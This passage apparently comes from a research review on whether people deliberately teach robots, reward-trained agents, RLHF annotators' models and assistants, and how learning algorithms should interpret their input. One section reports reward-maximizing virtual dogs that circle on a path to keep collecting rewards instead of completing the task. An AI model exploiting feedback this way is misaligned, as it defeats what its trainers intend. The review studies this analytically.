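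Operators differ a lot, but mostly in ways the teaching model doesn't describe. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. This may work for her, but the spoon may slip out of a robot's grip. The researchers say that even experts find it hard to tell which demonstrations are unreliable, because success depends on small variations in how someone carries out the movement.

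The equipment also affects what a demonstration looks like. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that guiding a robot by hand gave relatively consistent movements in two tasks that didn't involve pressing on anything, but variable and jerky ones when people had to push a bottle of sanitizer. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compares novices and experts putting a mug into a box by remote control, and measures how much the length and smoothness of each person's movements vary between attempts. The sample was so small that the researchers didn't run statistical tests.

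In these studies, consistent demonstrations count as better, but someone demonstrating in order to teach departs from the usual path on purpose. A system that tried to infer how pedagogic a robot operator is could mistake deviations caused by a clumsy joystick for deliberate teaching.

### Can people learn to teach robots?

Knowing what the robot has learned helps people teach it. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning to guide a small robot arm through a maze. The robot had to be able to start from anywhere in a start zone, and participants could give as many demonstrations as they thought it needed. This task is close to the Show condition because the learner has to generalize to situations the teacher hasn't shown.

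The researchers tested the robot from 140 starting points. They scored teachers on efficiency, which rises with the share of starting points the robot can handle and falls with the number of demonstrations. Median efficiency was 7.6% when teachers got no feedback and 13.4% when they saw a picture of the robot's predicted paths after each demonstration, with successes and failures marked. Adding rules about where to start each demonstration made no significant further difference (14%).

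With the picture, efficiency rose from 7.6 to 13.4, an increase of about 76%. Sena and Howard call this a relative improvement of approximately 180%, but that is roughly 13.4 as a percentage of 7.6 (176%). Each person went through all three conditions, so practice would explain part of the gain if everyone did them in the same order.

A picture like this is harder to provide outside a maze. In the second experiment, 36 people taught a larger robot to remove plants from a tray and throw them away. The robot took about 25 seconds per plant and the tray held 100, so watching it try them all would have taken about 40 minutes.

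Training also helps people teach robots. Machine teaching is the study of which examples would best teach a known learning algorithm, and researchers can use its results to coach human teachers. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) report in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* that coached novices improved by an average of 78.83%, measured by how accurately the robot learned, and by 63.69% at teaching skills that weren't part of their training. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) found that one guided session on one motor skill improved how people taught another. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), the effects of guidance also carried over to new tasks, and the robots benefited most in long ones.

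The skills in these studies were mostly simple, and the research teams overlap. Still, novices improved so much that they could hardly have been close to ideal teachers at the start. Everyone in these studies had the job of teaching, so claim 1, that people change their behavior when told to teach, may well hold when people teach robots. Claim 3, that the change helps the learner, may not hold, because a novice doesn't know what would help a particular algorithm.

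### The same action earns praise or punishment

People can train an agent without demonstrating anything, by rewarding or punishing what it does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people respond differently to the same action depending on how well the learner has been doing. An algorithm that treats each response as a fixed reward for the action would miss this.

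Researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog made the trip three times. After each step, the participant moved a slider to punish or reward it, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. On the first two trips, the dog took a bad, alright or good route, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took an "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but wasn't the shortest.

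The first step of the third trip earned an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The positive average was only just significantly above zero, but it clearly differed from both negative averages.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback reflects how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. In reinforcement learning, this is the advantage of an action:

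$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q - V$, where $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V$ is the value of the learner's usual behavior from there. Suppose the short route is worth 10, the alright route 5 and the bad route 0. Taking the alright route has an advantage of 5 for a dog that is usually bad and −5 for one that is usually good. It has an advantage of 0 for a dog that always takes it, yet people punished that dog at least as much as the good dog that got worse. The advantage explains why the feedback changed sign, but not how people treat a learner that repeats a mediocre performance.

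An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward can unlearn behavior its trainer praises. For example, a robot might value staying still at 6 and moving forward at 4. It stays still, and the trainer is pleased but gives only 1 point because the robot already knows what to do. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway towards the new reward, the value of staying still drops to 3.5 and the robot moves forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a wheeled robot with an algorithm called TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction.

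The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise for an action makes that action more likely. A robot learned five behaviors with COACH in under two minutes each. Its only trainer was one of the researchers who developed COACH, who knew how it worked and used strategies that suited it, so ordinary users might do worse.

### Rewards as messages

People also seem to use rewards and punishments to communicate what is right and wrong. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* by looking for patterns of feedback that would mislead a learner that only tries to maximize reward.

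Suppose a dog has to walk from tile A to tile B and then into the house. Its owner gives it 1 point for every step towards the house and takes away half a point for every step back. A dog that interprets the points as "right" and "wrong" can work out the route after a few steps. But a dog that wants as many points as possible can do better by pacing between the tiles. If it is at B, going inside earns 1 point and ends the game. Going back to A costs half a point, but then it can earn a point for returning to B. If the dog counts each step at 90% of the one before, pacing forever is worth

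$$\frac{0.9-0.5}{1-0.9^2}\approx2.1$$

so it never goes inside. The owner could prevent this by taking away more than about 0.7 points for a step back, or by giving points only when the dog enters the house.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by different dogs on a path beside a garden. They also judged which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would like overall. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would make it worthwhile for a dog to walk in circles. Another 80 people did the experiment with different labels on the scale. Half saw only physical labels, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half saw only verbal ones, such as a scolding or praise. The results were about the same, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group giving feedback that made circling worthwhile.

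In the first experiment, a cluster of 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 others rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. An algorithm designed for the first kind of feedback would misinterpret the second.

The most informative experiments used virtual dogs that learned from participants' feedback. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, with 30 training each of six learning algorithms. Two algorithms interpreted feedback as messages, and four were designed to maximize it. Participants had ten practice days, and their bonus depended on how well the dog did alone afterwards.

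People taught the message-reading dogs the whole route. They taught the reward-maximizing dogs to stay on the path, but many of those dogs kept collecting rewards there instead of going into the house. Although participants could see this, they didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than people with message-reading dogs did. In the first version, they even gave slightly larger ones to the two reward-maximizing dogs that planned ahead. A simulated teacher that saved its rewards for the house could train all six algorithms, so the task was possible.

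People in Vollmer and colleagues' study adapted to the robot mainly by repeating and slowing down their demonstrations. To adapt, participants training the dogs would have had to abandon the idea that a reward means "that was right", which is probably much harder.

These experiments are often relevant to AI systems because they study human feedback, but the participants thought they were training dogs or, in the last version, children. Someone who knows she is training a program that maximizes a number might choose her rewards more carefully. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Ho and Littman worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers, and some of the 2019 data had already appeared in a 2015 conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*.

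Later work supports the idea that feedback is a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to a more complex setting, the game Minecraft, where it learns from raw images. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a correction may concern one action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of what the agent may do. An agent that mistakes one of these for another will draw the wrong lesson even if it knows that the person is teaching.

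### Preference comparisons leave little room to teach

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the kinds of response annotators prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

An annotator can't do what people in the Show condition do, because she doesn't decide which responses to compare. Suppose she cares much more about honesty than politeness. If she sees a rude, honest answer next to a polite, evasive one, she can convey this by choosing the honest one, but she would have chosen it even if she weren't trying to teach. If both answers are equally honest, neither choice reveals how much honesty matters to her. Whoever selects the pair therefore determines what her choice can teach. *Reinforcement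 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this selection as a problem for the system's designers, who want to ask the most informative questions with a limited budget.

Annotators could still try to send a clearer signal by answering more consistently. A common model says that the probability of choosing response A over B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

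If people choose A 73% of the time, the estimated difference is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If they instead choose A 95% of the time to make sure the system learns that A is better, the estimate rises to ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. The system would then treat a mild preference as a strong one.

Annotators may not be expressing their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose people to train InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, which made it less likely to hire people who would teach the model something the researchers disagreed with. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the annotators convey the researchers' reward function.

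Even the annotators whom OpenAI selected to train GPT-3 agreed with each other only 76% of the time, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If each comparison had a single right answer and everyone made independent mistakes at the same rate, each person would be right about 86% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

That calculation treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, as most training methods do, but recent work questions this assumption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater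 State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in raters' states may explain some of the labels, and sets out what evidence would support or weaken this hypothesis.

No study appears to have measured whether annotators choose answers based on what a model will learn from them. Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum-game studies suggest that some might, at least on questions of fairness. But ordinary preference data is so inconsistent that a small amount of deliberate teaching would be very hard to detect in it.

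### Instructions to an assistant

Users who write instructions have the most freedom to teach, because they can say almost anything by adding a few words. Someone who wants a flight can tell an assistant to book the 9:40, or she can explain that she hates changing planes, which helps the assistant with later bookings as well as this one.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) models how speakers choose between giving an instruction and describing what is valuable. In its simulations, instructions work best when the speaker knows what situation the listener faces, and descriptions work best when the listener may face many situations. A listener who understands this can infer what the speaker values and how far ahead she is thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on simulations and that the speaker model still needs testing against people's behavior.

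Such a listener could misread a user who is just in a hurry. If she types "book the 9:40" because it is quicker, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she only cares about today. Many users also have no reason to teach a system for the future, either because they don't expect it to remember or because they haven't thought about it, like the people who accepted Treiman and colleagues' consent notices without reading them.

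### Do methods that assume teaching work with real people?

Most methods that assume people choose their demonstrations deliberately have shown their advantages with simulated teachers. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) starts from the laboratory finding that people choose demonstrations to make their goals clear. In its example, a green block and a red block lie close together, with a blue block further away. If the goal is to put the blue and green blocks together, moving the blue block would also put it near the red one. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

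In one study, a simulated robot teacher learned to prefer movements from which it could correctly infer its own goal, and a learner did the same with its own movements. The pair learned faster than standard agents and misidentified fewer goals, especially with few demonstrations. But the teacher and learner used the same inference method, so the teacher's demonstrations suited the learner by design. People may judge quite differently which movements are clear to a robot.

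Losey and O'Malley's model assumes that the robot's behavior doesn't affect how someone teaches, and it was tested only on simulated people. But participants in Vollmer and colleagues' study changed their demonstrations in response to a robot's eyes and actions.

With real people, assuming that they teach gave algorithms no advantage on Milli and Dragan's colored-tile data and only a marginal one in Malik and colleagues' cooking game. The algorithm that learned more from Show demonstrations interpreted them literally, without assuming that people were teaching. So there is evidence that machines learn more when people teach, but little evidence that assuming people teach helps them learn.

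Feedback is the exception. Dogs controlled by algorithms that treated people's rewards as communication learned the whole route from real people in all three versions of the experiment. One of these algorithms initially considered all 2,592 possible ways of moving around the grid, while the other considered only the 398 that would be best for some assignment of rewards to tiles. In every version, people had more success with the first, which made the weaker assumption, even though it had more possibilities to rule out.

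A method that doesn't assume people are teaching can also work with real people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's behavior, and the agent learned only slightly less well from their ratings than from simulated ones. The group was small, and the paper lists one of them as having expertise in machine learning and three in reinforcement learning.

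### Where does claim 5 hold?

Claim 5 has partial support for robots. People repeat and slow down their demonstrations in response to a robot, but no study here compares showing a robot how to do a task with simply doing it. It is also unclear whether operators who record large datasets without watching the robot learn would adapt their demonstrations in the same way. If the robot copies movements, its designers probably don't want the kind of detours that people make in the grid experiments.

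The evidence is strongest for people who reward and punish an agent. They adjust their feedback to the agent's progress and use it to communicate, even when the learner is an algorithm that can't understand the message. The main reason for caution is that participants believed they were training a dog or a child. Designers would still be safer treating this feedback as a comment on the agent's behavior than as a reward to maximize.

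Claim 5 is untested for annotators who make preference comparisons. It probably matters less there than in the other settings, because annotators will usually give the same answer whether or not they want to teach. Whether they answer consistently and whose preferences their answers represent are more pressing problems.

Claim 5 is also untested for users who instruct an assistant, although they have the most opportunities to teach. An assistant that treats a user's every choice of words as a deliberate lesson relies on a model that researchers have tested only in simulations.
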